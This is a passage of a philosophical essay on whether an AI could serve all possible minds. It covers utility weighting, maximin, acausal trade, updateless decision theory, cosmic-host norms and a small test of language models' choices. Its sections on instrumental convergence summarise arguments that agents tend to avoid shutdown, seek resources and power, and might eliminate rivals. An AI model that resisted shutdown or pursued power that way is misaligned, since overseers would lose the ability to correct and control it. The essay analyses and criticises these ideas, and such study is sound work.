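Designers could also weight minds by how often they actually arise, in which case exact opposites would rarely have equal weight. An animal that sought injury as strongly as its relatives avoided it would leave few descendants. Engineers who build a robot to deliver parcels have no reason to build another that wants every parcel lost. A programmer may reverse the sign of a utility function by mistake, but will probably correct it.

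Existing minds often oppose one another, but hardly ever about everything. Suppose two chess players are competing for a prize and the hall might catch fire. The three possible outcomes are that the first player wins, the second player wins, or the hall burns. The first player gives these utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the second gives them 0.6, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.6, 1.6 and 0, so the players' preferences about who wins cancel, but an AI maximising the total would still try to prevent a fire. The first player's exact opposite would want the hall to burn, with utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 for the same outcomes.

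The next table compares the weighting methods on one decision, whether to plant trees. Tree-lovers give planting a utility of 1 and tree-haters give it −1. For the last row, suppose that 990 of every 1,000 minds that care about trees love them.

| Weights | Tree-lovers | Tree-haters | Total for planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Simplicity, programs give scores | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 | 3/4,096 |
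| Simplicity, programs give costs | 1/4,096 | 1/1,024 | −3/4,096 |
| Simplicity, programs begin with POS or NEG | 1/2,048 | 1/2,048 | 0 |
| Frequency | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Frequency and simplicity can be linked through the choice of reference machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a very complex reference machine could resemble the real world so closely that an agent would face each kind of challenge about as often in the test as in reality. A similar machine for minds would have short programs for common kinds of mind. Legg and Veness used a very simple machine instead, partly because realistic ones are much harder to develop.

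Frequency weights have the considerable advantage of depending on facts rather than on a programmer's conventions. But the designers still have to decide where to count minds. If they count only minds that arise in the actual universe, a mind that never arises gets no weight, so the function no longer covers all possible minds. It also becomes vulnerable again to anyone who can manufacture millions of minds.

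If the designers count across possible universes, they need a probability for each universe. If they gave simpler universes higher probabilities, the result would again depend on the choice of reference machine, though probably less, because wherever minds evolve, those that try to survive will tend to outnumber those that try to die, whichever language someone uses to describe the universe.

One can also ask why a kind of mind should count for more because it is common. Among existing minds, a thousand tree-lovers count for more than one because each of them has a claim. But the fact that evolution seldom produces tree-haters doesn't make a merely possible tree-hater any less possible. Anyone who gives it less weight for that reason no longer treats possible minds equally, and comes close to saying that what matters is which minds actually exist.

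### Rules other than addition

The argument so far assumes that the AI adds utilities. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that an advanced AI shouldn't have a utility function, because such functions run into difficulty when there are several independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another. The conflict between U and −U is simpler, since the two minds use the same scale and disagree only about which end is better. But rules other than addition give different answers for this pair.

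Maximin chooses the outcome in which the worst-off mind does best. In the valley, the first mind's utilities for forest, grassland and glass are 1, 0.6 and 0, and its opposite's are 0, 0.4 and 1. The lowest utility for each outcome is therefore 0, 0.4 and 0, so maximin picks grassland as a compromise, even though all three outcomes have the same sum.

The compromise disappears when all possible minds count. Some possible mind likes forest and glass but considers grassland the worst outcome, so grassland's lowest figure is also 0. Every outcome is the worst one for some possible mind, so maximin gives every outcome 0 and the AI is as indifferent as before. Weights can't help, because maximin scores each outcome only by the mind that does worst, however little weight that mind would have in a sum.

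Allowing lotteries makes little difference. For the original pair, tossing a coin between forest and glass gives each mind an expected utility of 0.5, slightly more than the worse-off mind gets from grassland. But all possible minds include some that want only one of the three outcomes and are indifferent between the other two. Such a mind's expected utility is the probability of the outcome it wants, so the AI does best for the worst-off mind by giving forest, grassland and glass a probability of one third each. With a million possible outcomes, applying maximin to all possible minds would mean choosing the future at random, with each outcome getting one chance in a million, however terrible it was.

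Dividing resources seems more promising. The AI could give each mind part of the valley and do what that mind wants there. This works well for minds that care mainly about their own part, but it can't raise the total satisfaction of two exact opposites. If one has utility U, the other has 1 − U, so the total is always 1. If half the valley becomes forest and half becomes glass, each may be 50% satisfied. If the first mind cares mostly about having *some* forest, it may be 90% satisfied with half a valley, but its opposite is then only 10% satisfied.

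Dividing a galaxy among all possible minds also requires weights, because equal shares among infinitely many minds would be zero. With simplicity weights, a mind whose shortest program is 10 bits long would get 1/1,024 of a galaxy of 100 billion stars, or about 98 million stars, and a mind that took 40 bits would get less than a tenth of one star. A program for a humanlike mind would be enormously longer, so any particular human's share would be too small to use. The choice of reference machine, which determined whether the adding AI planted trees or felled them, would also determine how many stars each mind got.

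A more cautious AI might make only changes that benefit some mind and harm none. No such change exists for two minds with utility functions U and −U, because whatever raises one function lowers the other by the same amount. Minds with merely different priorities can often strike a bargain that leaves both better off, but these two can't.

Leike and Hutter proved a similar result about agents. If the environments include all the computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a new policy differs from an old one, the two choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever after the old policy's action and 0 forever after the new one's. The new policy does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every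 environment.

For any two outcomes, some possible mind prefers the first and another prefers the second, so every change harms some possible mind. If the AI may choose any outcome that it can't improve for one mind without harming another, it may choose any outcome, including turning the valley to glass. If it needs every possible mind's consent before it changes anything, it can never change anything, and the designers have to decide what counts as leaving the valley alone.

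## Is there anything that nearly all minds would favour?

Every outcome is the worst one for some possible mind, and with suitable weights, one mind's liking for an outcome cancels out the dislike of a mind with opposite preferences. But a tree-lover and a tree-hater would each like to be the one who decides what happens to a valley. Perhaps possible minds need some of the same means even if they share no ends.

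### Having an outcome and having a choice

The mind that likes forest best and glass least has an exact opposite, and on a scale from 0 to 1, every outcome averages 0.5 for the two of them. But if each mind in turn could choose as if the valley belonged to it alone, the original would pick forest and its opposite would pick glass. Each would get 1, so the average would be 1. Reversing a utility function turns its best outcome into its worst, but a mind with the reversed function can still get its own best outcome if it is able to choose.

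Suppose more generally that each mind's utility for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A mind that can choose among n outcomes takes its favourite. The chance that all n utilities fall below some number x is xⁿ, so the average of the highest one is n/(n + 1). One option is therefore worth 0.5 on average, two are worth 0.67, three 0.75 and nine 0.9. Extra options never make a mind worse off in this model, though each adds less than the one before.

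### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and none if it were switched off. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources, if doing so had no downside, to keep checking that it had made them correctly. If Bostrom is right, an observer might predict some of what a mind will do without knowing its final goals.

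Bostrom added several qualifications. An agent with a reliable adviser may need little intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. An agent may also find it pointless to expand if its rivals already hold all the accessible resources.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. They define the POWER of a state s as

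POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The average runs over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front converts a total into a reward per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever expects a total of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Subtracting 0.5 for the present step leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 0.5. If the agent can move to any of three states and stay there, the same calculation gives 0.75. These match the earlier values for one option and three options.

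POWER depends on which reward functions are likely. If the agent is certain to want only to be off, the "off" state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also proved results that hold for any starting reward function, by counting its permutations. The earlier six minds, one for each way of assigning the same three utilities to forest, grassland and glass, produced a tie between the three outcomes. An AI might instead have to choose between turning the valley into glass today and preserving it, so that it can become forest or grassland later. Two of the six minds like glass best, but the other four would preserve the valley if they were in control, so the same permutations that produced a tie now produce a majority for keeping a choice open.

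The general theorem compares two states, A and B. If everything the agent could do from B has a counterpart among the things it could do from A, then at least as many permutations give A more POWER as give B more. Under further conditions, the same holds for whether going to A or going to B is optimal. As a result, most reward functions give a very patient agent a reason to avoid shutdown. For example, Pac-Man would probably not walk straight into a ghost, whatever he wanted, because dying leaves him in a single final state, while staying alive lets him reach thousands of others.

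Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent always acts optimally and knows which state it is in. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely but left the proof to later work. Counting permutations also weights each one equally, although, as they acknowledge, designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Simplicity weighting could also change the result if the programming language happened to give more weight to the two glass-loving minds.

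### How far the agreement goes

Even if power would be useful to have, pursuing it may not be rational. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to improve itself first.

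Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is just as likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring resources. This restates the tie between outcomes in terms of probability. In a series of choices, he finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. But he also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and plans for gaining power tend to leave more to chance. Discussing his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

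He does find some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject that claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has the goal. This may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational in itself. But suppose an agent chooses its acts by how many trees they will produce. It still has a reason not to take a pill that would end its love of trees, because it can foresee that fewer trees will grow if it does.

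In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts can support the alarming conclusions. On one common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Suppose a baker's robot has a 99.99% chance of producing a loaf, and seizing a second mill would raise this to 99.991%. Seizing the mill promotes the goal on this account, but by so little that almost any competing consideration would outweigh it.

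Power is also hard to measure without knowing an agent's goals. Whether a ship or a library gives someone more power depends on whether they are an explorer or a scholar. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since an agent that could have both the ship and the library needn't choose between them.

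Counting options faces a similar difficulty. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem's defenders accept this, designers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If the defenders reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, they can no longer infer anything from the number of states.

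The valley example has the same problem. Forest and grassland outnumbered glass by two to one, but if the designers distinguish clear, green and brown glass, glass has three of the five outcomes. Most permutations then favour keeping the choice of colours over keeping the choice of plants. To justify counting the colours as one outcome, the designers would have to know that minds care less about the colour of glass than about the difference between grass and trees, but many possible minds care about the colour at least as much.

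Thorstad also objects that permutations show how *other* agents would behave, whereas an actual agent acts on its own values. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular AI will do, but it matters less for a universal utility function, which is supposed to take account of those other agents anyway. His remaining point applies to both. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. Minds generally find some power useful, but that doesn't show they agree on how much to seek or what to sacrifice for it.

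### Turning shared means into ends

In 2008 Roko Mijic, a mathematics student, proposed a moral theory based on such agreement. Someone who wants as many red-haired people as possible and someone who wants as many prayers to Zeus as possible both need scientific and technical progress. Mijic thought progress required knowledge and creativity, and creativity required some freedom and diversity, because people who all think alike have fewer new ideas. Even a paperclip maximiser might value these things as means. Mijic called them "universal instrumental values". In a reply, Yudkowsky summarised the proposal as the view that people should adopt as ends whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as means. Mijic thought the builders of a powerful AI should use something like CEV instead. He was interested in universal instrumental values as a way to formalise transhumanism, the movement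 for improving human beings through technology.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a means is pointless if nobody uses it for anything. Nearly every agent needs some way to travel, and driving is useful for getting chocolate or going to dinner parties, but it would be absurd to drive around for ever with no destination. He also objected that valuing a means as an end counts it twice. Suppose an AI values each tree it plants at 1 and has ten units of fuel, which matter only because each lets it plant one tree. Planting ten trees scores 10. If the programmers also value each unit of fuel in the tank at 2 as an end, keeping the fuel scores 20, so the AI never plants a tree. It would also keep the fuel if its original goal had been to fell trees.

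Yudkowsky also suspected that human taste had shaped Mijic's list. Mijic included creativity but not driving, and had no fixed rule to explain the difference. A commenter called Marcello suggested a much nastier candidate, destroying all other agents with different goals. Someone else replied that this would take enormous resources and that animals usually do better by doing other things than by waging war on their own species. That is a good reply for animals of roughly equal strength, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could easily remove its rivals. Bostrom thinks an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats.

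Carl, a reader of Mijic's blog, raised a deeper objection. If one agent wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants as much suffering as possible, each wants power for agents like itself, but would rather nobody gained power than its enemies did. Mijic answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. But an AI that acts on behalf of all of them can't consider them in isolation, because its actions affect them all.

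Carl's point also explains why the average of 0.75 doesn't give a universal utility function anything to maximise. "I control the valley" describes a different future for each mind. The forest-lover would turn the valley into forest, and its opposite would turn it into glass. The average combines the utility of forest for minds that would choose forest with the utility of glass for minds that would choose glass, but the valley can't be both. Similarly, every player in a tournament may want to win, even though there is no result they all want.

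If the AI itself holds the power, its value to each mind depends entirely on how the AI uses it. An AI that fills the valley with batteries and never draws on them serves neither the tree-lover nor the tree-hater. Similarly, Bostrom notes that mechanised looms made weaving more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reason to oppose them. He concludes that the harms and benefits of a technology depend on whose final values one uses to judge it.

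Mijic's theory also lacks the wide agreement that was supposed to be its appeal. He was persuaded by the idea that most agents pursue the same thing as a means, but most agents wouldn't treat this as a reason to adopt it as an end. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would still want paperclips. After long thought, Mijic largely accepted this criticism. He agreed that finding universality attractive is itself a preference, which another agent can reject.

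### Keeping options open for others

A more modest AI might try to avoid closing off choices, without treating power as an end. This makes sense for designers who don't yet know what the AI should aim at but expect to find out. If they preserve all three options for the valley and later learn whose utilities to use, they can expect 0.75 instead of 0.5. The extra options are worth nothing if they never learn this or never act on it.

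Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and others introduced around 2019, was an early attempt to build this kind of caution into an AI. The designers pick auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise the AI for any act that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a robot carrying a box gets a reward of 1 for going straight through a vase and 0.9 for going round it. Smashing the vase changes its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals by 0.3 on average, and going round changes it by 0.02. Subtracting these penalties gives 0.7 and 0.88, so the robot goes round. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the robot from acquiring power.

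This calculation measures only the robot's own abilities. The robot's designers hope that preserving these will usually preserve other people's as well, since smashing a vase, for example, leaves neither the robot nor anyone else able to use it. But a robot that locked its owner in a cupboard might lose very little ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.

Other researchers have therefore measured the options of the person the AI is supposed to help. One measure, empowerment, is how much someone's actions can influence what they later perceive. In a simple world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of distinct situations the person can reach, so an assistant that increases that number from four to eight by opening a door raises the person's empowerment from 2 bits to 3. Turner and colleagues reported that in earlier studies, agents that maximised a human's empowerment behaved helpfully,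 while agents that minimised it in a two-player game behaved like adversaries. They also described situations in which POWER matches people's intuitions and empowerment doesn't. They admitted that they didn't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

An assistant of this kind has a considerable advantage over one that tries to satisfy desires, because it doesn't have to work out what the person wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone. But it must still decide which situations count as distinct, so the problem of the coloured glass applies to it too.

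The AI must also decide whose options to preserve. Suppose Ann and Bob share the valley, and their utilities for its three possible futures are random and unrelated. If neither influences what happens, they expect 0.5 each, or 1 in total. If Ann chooses, she expects 0.75 and Bob still expects 0.5. The total is then 1.25, and it is the same if Bob chooses, so the AI should prefer that one of them choose but has no reason based on the totals to pick Ann over Bob. If their utilities are exact opposites, Ann's 0.75 leaves Bob with 0.25, so his loss cancels her gain and the total falls back to 1.

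The result is better if the AI can divide the options. Suppose Ann and Bob share twelve plots of land, and each will settle on the best plot available to them. Giving them six plots each yields a total of 6/7 + 6/7, or about 1.71, whereas giving Ann eleven and Bob one yields 11/12 + 1/2, or about 1.42. Maximising the total favours equal shares because each extra option adds less than the one before. But this rule, like a sum of desires, rewards anyone who manufactures new minds. Taking one plot from someone who has twelve lowers the total by about 0.006, while giving it to a newly made mind that has only one plot raises it by about 0.17.

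The Babyeaters look like an easier case, because a child who is eaten loses every choice it would have had, while adults who must stop eating children lose only one custom. An AI that counted options would side with the children however strongly the adults felt. But ignoring the strength of desires can have terrible results in other cases. A prisoner who can choose among a thousand library books but can't leave has more options, on a crude count, than one whose only choice is whether to go home to his daughter. An AI couldn't tell which prisoner is better off without knowing what they want.

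## Would bargaining with absent minds give an AI reason to serve them?

Two agents can serve each other's wants without sharing them. A baker with no interest in shoemaking will give bread to a cobbler who mends his boots. If an AI could trade like this with every possible mind, its own goals alone might give it a reason to serve them all, so even Williams could accept that reason. But most of those minds are absent. Some may live too far away ever to exchange a signal with the AI, and the rest don't exist.

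### An agreement made in advance

An agent that didn't know which values it would have, or whether it would be in control, might agree to a compromise between all the values it could have. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes two AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega, an imaginary being that can calculate and predict almost anything, uses the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them will control the universe. If the digit is odd, the paperclip AI takes control and can make either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple AI takes control and can make either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips.

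As long as neither AI knows the digit, both do best by agreeing that the winner will hand control to the loser. The agreement gives the paperclip AI a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips, rather than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

Suppose that a million possible agents could negotiate before any of them knew which would exist, and that each cared how its own goals fared even if another agent existed instead. Their best agreement would be for whichever agent came to exist to maximise a weighted sum of all million utility functions. If every possible mind took part, this sum would be a universal utility function, and they could reach it without a shared morality. Scott Alexander explored similar ideas, half in jest, in *The Hour I First Believed*, published on April Fools' Day 2018. Issawiki's page of the same name quotes an early suggestion of this kind, that all sufficiently reflective agents in all possible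 worlds should trade and adopt one compromise set of preferences.

The negotiators would still need weights and a common scale, and exact opposites would have nothing to offer each other.

### Trading without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot interact, each acting on what it infers the other would do. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. It can reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and lives among plenty of art and plenty of misery, which it could easily relieve. Suppose that creating more art is worth 1 to this second agent, and that relieving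 the misery is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about suffering.

| First agent helps | Second agent helps | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Itself | 1 | 1 |
| The other | The other | 100 | 100 |
| Itself | The other | 101 | 0 |
| The other | Itself | 0 | 101 |

Whatever the second agent does, the first gets 1 more by helping itself. Neither can reward, punish or observe the other. But if they think about the problem in the same way, they will probably make the same choice, so the outcome will probably be one of the first two rows. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's should cooperate if it is more than 50.5% sure that the two choices will match. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983.

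Causal decision theorists reject bargaining with absent minds. They count only what a choice causes, and since neither agent can affect the other, they think each should serve its own interests.

### Insurance that comes too late

Oesterheld's two agents both exist, but Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, asked whether an agent should also honour an imaginary agreement with agents that don't exist, based on how likely various values were before anyone had them. The case for doing so looks like the usual case against causal decision theory, but he argued that the two are quite different.

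In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Omega has already filled the boxes, so a causal reasoner takes both and gets $1,000. If it had known about the game before Omega made the prediction, it would have rewritten its decision-making so that it took only the closed box. Its wish for money would have been enough reason to do this, without a new theory of rationality.

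The counterfactual mugging is a harder case. In the version quoted in *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), God tosses a coin and asks for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, God pays $1,000,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $5 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = $499,997.50, so an agent that considers the game beforehand will commit to paying. An agent that first hears about it after the coin has landed heads can only lose $5. Armstrong held that this agent has no profit motive for paying, whatever the philosophical arguments. He compared the coin to the sum 17 × 19. Someone who doesn't yet know whether the answer is 323 could promise to pay if it is, but they would do better to work it out first.

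An agent can often commit itself early, but not before it exists. Suppose Omega tells an AI that there was a 50% chance of its builders making a different AI instead, with values that this one finds stupid. Serving those values now would leave this AI worse off. In return, the other AI would have served this AI's values if the builders had made it instead. The agreement might have been worth making before the builders chose, but neither AI existed then to make it. Armstrong compared it to insurance against never existing, which nobody can buy in time. Once the AI exists, the agreement can only make it worse off, and an AI that refused would never have a reason to change its mind.

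He allowed for some exceptions. A large network of agents might have committed themselves to the agreement and to enforcing it, and then an AI could gain by joining. Or somebody might have simulated both AIs before building one, and let the simulations negotiate. Each simulation would gain by agreeing, whereas the AI that was eventually built would not. But an AI that can't tell whether it is a simulation may do well to agree. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it is simulated, and agreeing would gain it 10 if it is and lose it 1 if it isn't, its expected gain from agreeing is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

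The agreement could also be worthwhile if all possible worlds are real. The AI that the builders never made would then exist in some other world, and an AI that cared about what happened there could want to make a deal with it. Armstrong considered this ordinary acausal trade, no different in principle from trading with a distant part of our own universe.

### The updateless reply

Updateless decision theorists would pay the $5. They recommend that an agent choose the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, and stick to that policy even when it turns out badly. In Wei Dai's story, the paperclip AI wakes up in control and confirms that the digit is odd. The staples AI then asks for the universe, arguing that both would have agreed to this before they knew the digit. An updateless paperclip AI would hand over the universe and get no paperclips.

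One participant in the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* argued that since both AIs can work out the digit, the staples AI has nothing to offer, so the paperclip AI should keep everything. The reply was that handing over control seems less absurd if Omega explains the arrangement before the AI can calculate the digit. The AI would then seem right to turn itself into one that hands over control. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which describes itself as speculative, considers a programmer who has to write the AI's decision procedure while uncertain about the digit. The programmer would probably want the AI to pay later, even after it has seen a proof of the answer.

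The updateless paperclip AI still values only paperclips, but it counts those that the staples AI would have given it if the digit had been even. Armstrong's AI gives no weight to benefits in worlds that it knows aren't real. I don't think a defender of either approach can refute the other without assuming the point at issue, but Armstrong has the stronger argument about building an AI. A programmer has a reason to make the AI updateless about digits and coins whose results the programmer doesn't yet know. But human programmers already know that they exist and roughly what they value, so it is also too late for them to insure against humans never having evolved.

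*Notes on can you control the past* suggests a way round the problem of lateness. Two agents can cooperate if they share a decision procedure, even if the rest of their minds differ, and the same procedure may run in several places at different times. An AI's decision procedure could therefore be much older than the AI, if aliens built a machine that used it a billion years ago. But that machine is or was real, so this supports cooperating with agents that exist somewhere, not with every possible mind.

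### Deals with distant civilisations

Oesterheld's proposal concerns only real agents. He thinks the universe is probably so large that many civilisations exist beyond our reach, and that some of their members reason about cooperation much as we do. They can't help us on Earth, but they can promote our values where they are.

He argues that all of them should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Suppose each of two agents can take 1 for itself or give the other 1.5. If each counts its own utility double, it values taking at 2 and giving at 1.5, so it takes. If both weight the two utilities equally, each gives, and both end up with 1.5 instead of 1. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where none of them can be made better off without making another worse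 off.

This closely resembles a universal utility function, but its weights must make the deal worth joining. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a beggar and a millionaire that gives their wishes equal weight. The millionaire spends half her fortune on what the beggar wants and gets almost nothing back, so she has no reason to take part. Oesterheld would start by seeking weights that give everyone the same expected gain, and then probably adjust the gains for how common each set of values is and how many resources its holders contribute. Suppose the inhabitants of ninety-nine planets want forests, those of one planet want glass, and cooperation produces 100 units of benefit. If the two sets of values split the benefit equally, the glass planet gains 50 units and each forest planet only about half a unit. If planets instead share the benefit in proportion to their contributions, and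 all contribute the same amount, each gains 1 unit.

Treutlein argues against adding normalised utilities, because this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the largest product of the participants' gains. For example, gains of 4 and 4 are better by this rule than gains of 7 and 2, because their product is 16 rather than 14.

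In his model, the outcome also depends heavily on what agents believe about one another. Suppose there are two types of agent with different goals, and quadrupling the resources spent on a goal only doubles the result. Each agent may think its own type is more common, because its own existence is some evidence of that. The next table shows the Nash solution when both types have the same degree of belief in each other.

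| Chance that a distant agent is of the other type | Resources each gives to the other's goal | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

As each type becomes less confident that the others exist, it gives less and expects less in return, so the gain from trade falls roughly with the square of that confidence. The gain falls more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster. An agent that is certain a type doesn't exist expects nothing from it, so a mind known to be merely possible has nothing to trade with.

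### Partners that nobody can identify

These calculations assume that agents know what their partners want. Armstrong points out elsewhere in *Acausal trade* that distant agents know nothing about any particular AI. At best, they have statistical estimates of how often life evolves and what it tends to become. An unusual AI can't tell them that it exists, so few of them will do anything for it, and it loses little by ignoring them. If every agent is unusual enough, no trade may happen.

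The AI also has far too many possible partners to consider. For every civilisation that might reward it for planting trees, it can imagine another that would reward it for felling them. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, because anyone who considers a god that rewards belief should also consider gods that punish it.

Oesterheld replies that biological and cultural evolution give at least weak evidence about which values are common, so it is reasonable to guess that more civilisations care about their children than about the number of living cats modulo 241. Such evidence may be enough to support the general policies he recommends, which include moral reflection, pluralism, and giving up a resource that is only mildly useful to oneself but very valuable to others. It isn't nearly enough to specify a utility function. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* adds that someone who is deeply uncertain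 about the value of such distant influence will probably remain deeply uncertain about what is best overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject lists papers up to 2025 but says the subject isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### Norms instead of trades

A proposal called acausal normalcy is meant to avoid the problem of identifying partners. An AI would ask which norms almost any civilisation could accept after reflection, rather than modelling particular civilisations. Respect for boundaries is a plausible candidate. Cells have membranes, people have skin and countries have borders, and most agents would like others to ask before crossing theirs. On this view, aliens ought to get our consent before they visit Earth. An AI could work this out by argument, much as moral philosophers already do. But a norm that forbids invading other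 civilisations leaves most of an AI's goals undecided, and the proposal's supporters don't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the idea a more hierarchical form. The cosmic host is the entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists and that it may support norms for everyone else. He wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects those norms. One reason is prudence, since the host might treat us according to how our AI behaves. He also sees a moral reason, which he illustrates with a shared sleeping compartment on a train. If the other passengers have all asked to keep the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it should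 still leave it open.

Nobody has heard from the cosmic host, so an AI would have to guess its norms. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), Bostrom's argument requires advanced civilisations that are rational in some sense, can coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must be binding on us or prudent for us to follow, and an AI must be able to discover them. The essay considers civilisations that hide, lie dormant for billions of years or don't care what happens elsewhere. It also expresses doubt that very different minds would reason similarly enough to cooperate without contact.

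*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) tested whether language models would favour such norms in 30 fictional scenarios, each offering a choice between human welfare, reducing suffering and the norms of the cosmic host. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the host's norms 18% of the time without special instructions, and 35% of the time when the prompt included principles that treated a cosmic host as 90% likely. The same principles moved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points. Most results came from three runs, so they are weak evidence even about these models, and a model's choice in a story can't show whether the norms exist.

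### Bargaining power

These bargains don't count all reasons impartially. Bostrom lists several ways in which a cosmic order might distribute influence, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy. Suppose one civilisation has ten billion people and the energy of a single star, and another consists of one machine with a thousand stars. The first gets ten billion times as many votes as the second if votes go to persons, but the second gets a thousand times as many as the first if votes go to energy. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on the scheme we find fairest, and he allows that the norms may reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that a rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination, not a norm. In that case, an AI might still obey out of prudence, but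 its moral reason to do so would be much weaker.

Threats can make the result worse. What agents accept in a bargain depends on what will happen if they don't agree, so an agent can gain by preparing to do something the others would dislike. A civilisation with no interest in a valley could plan to destroy it unless others made concessions. Treutlein shows that if such threats set the starting point, the Nash solution can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He doesn't think coercion should matter between agents that never communicate, but he leaves open how to choose the starting point. He also shows that some agents can sometimes do better by abandoning the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

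In Oesterheld's version, an agent should help even cooperators who can't help it, because its choice is evidence that other agents that it can't help will help it. A weak civilisation can therefore benefit without directly helping those that help it. But the argument gives no reason to help minds that don't reason about cooperation in this way, unless some cooperator cares about them.

The Babyeaters' children would do badly under such a bargain if weights depend on resources, because they have none to set against those of the adults' whole civilisation. When an AI added up the wishes of existing minds, the custom could continue only if each adult's attachment to it outweighed ninety-nine children's wishes to live. Humans could still bargain on the children's behalf, but they would have to offer the adults something in return for sparing them.

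## Is it arbitrary to start from human values, or do they already make room for other minds?

A bargain leaves out any mind that has nothing to offer, such as a Babyeater child. Anyone who wants an AI to serve such minds needs a moral argument, and the obvious one is that it is arbitrary to build one species' wishes into a machine that may govern many species. The usual reply is that people already care about other species and would care more if they thought about it longer, so an AI that followed humanity's considered wishes would look after them too.

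### The charge of arbitrariness

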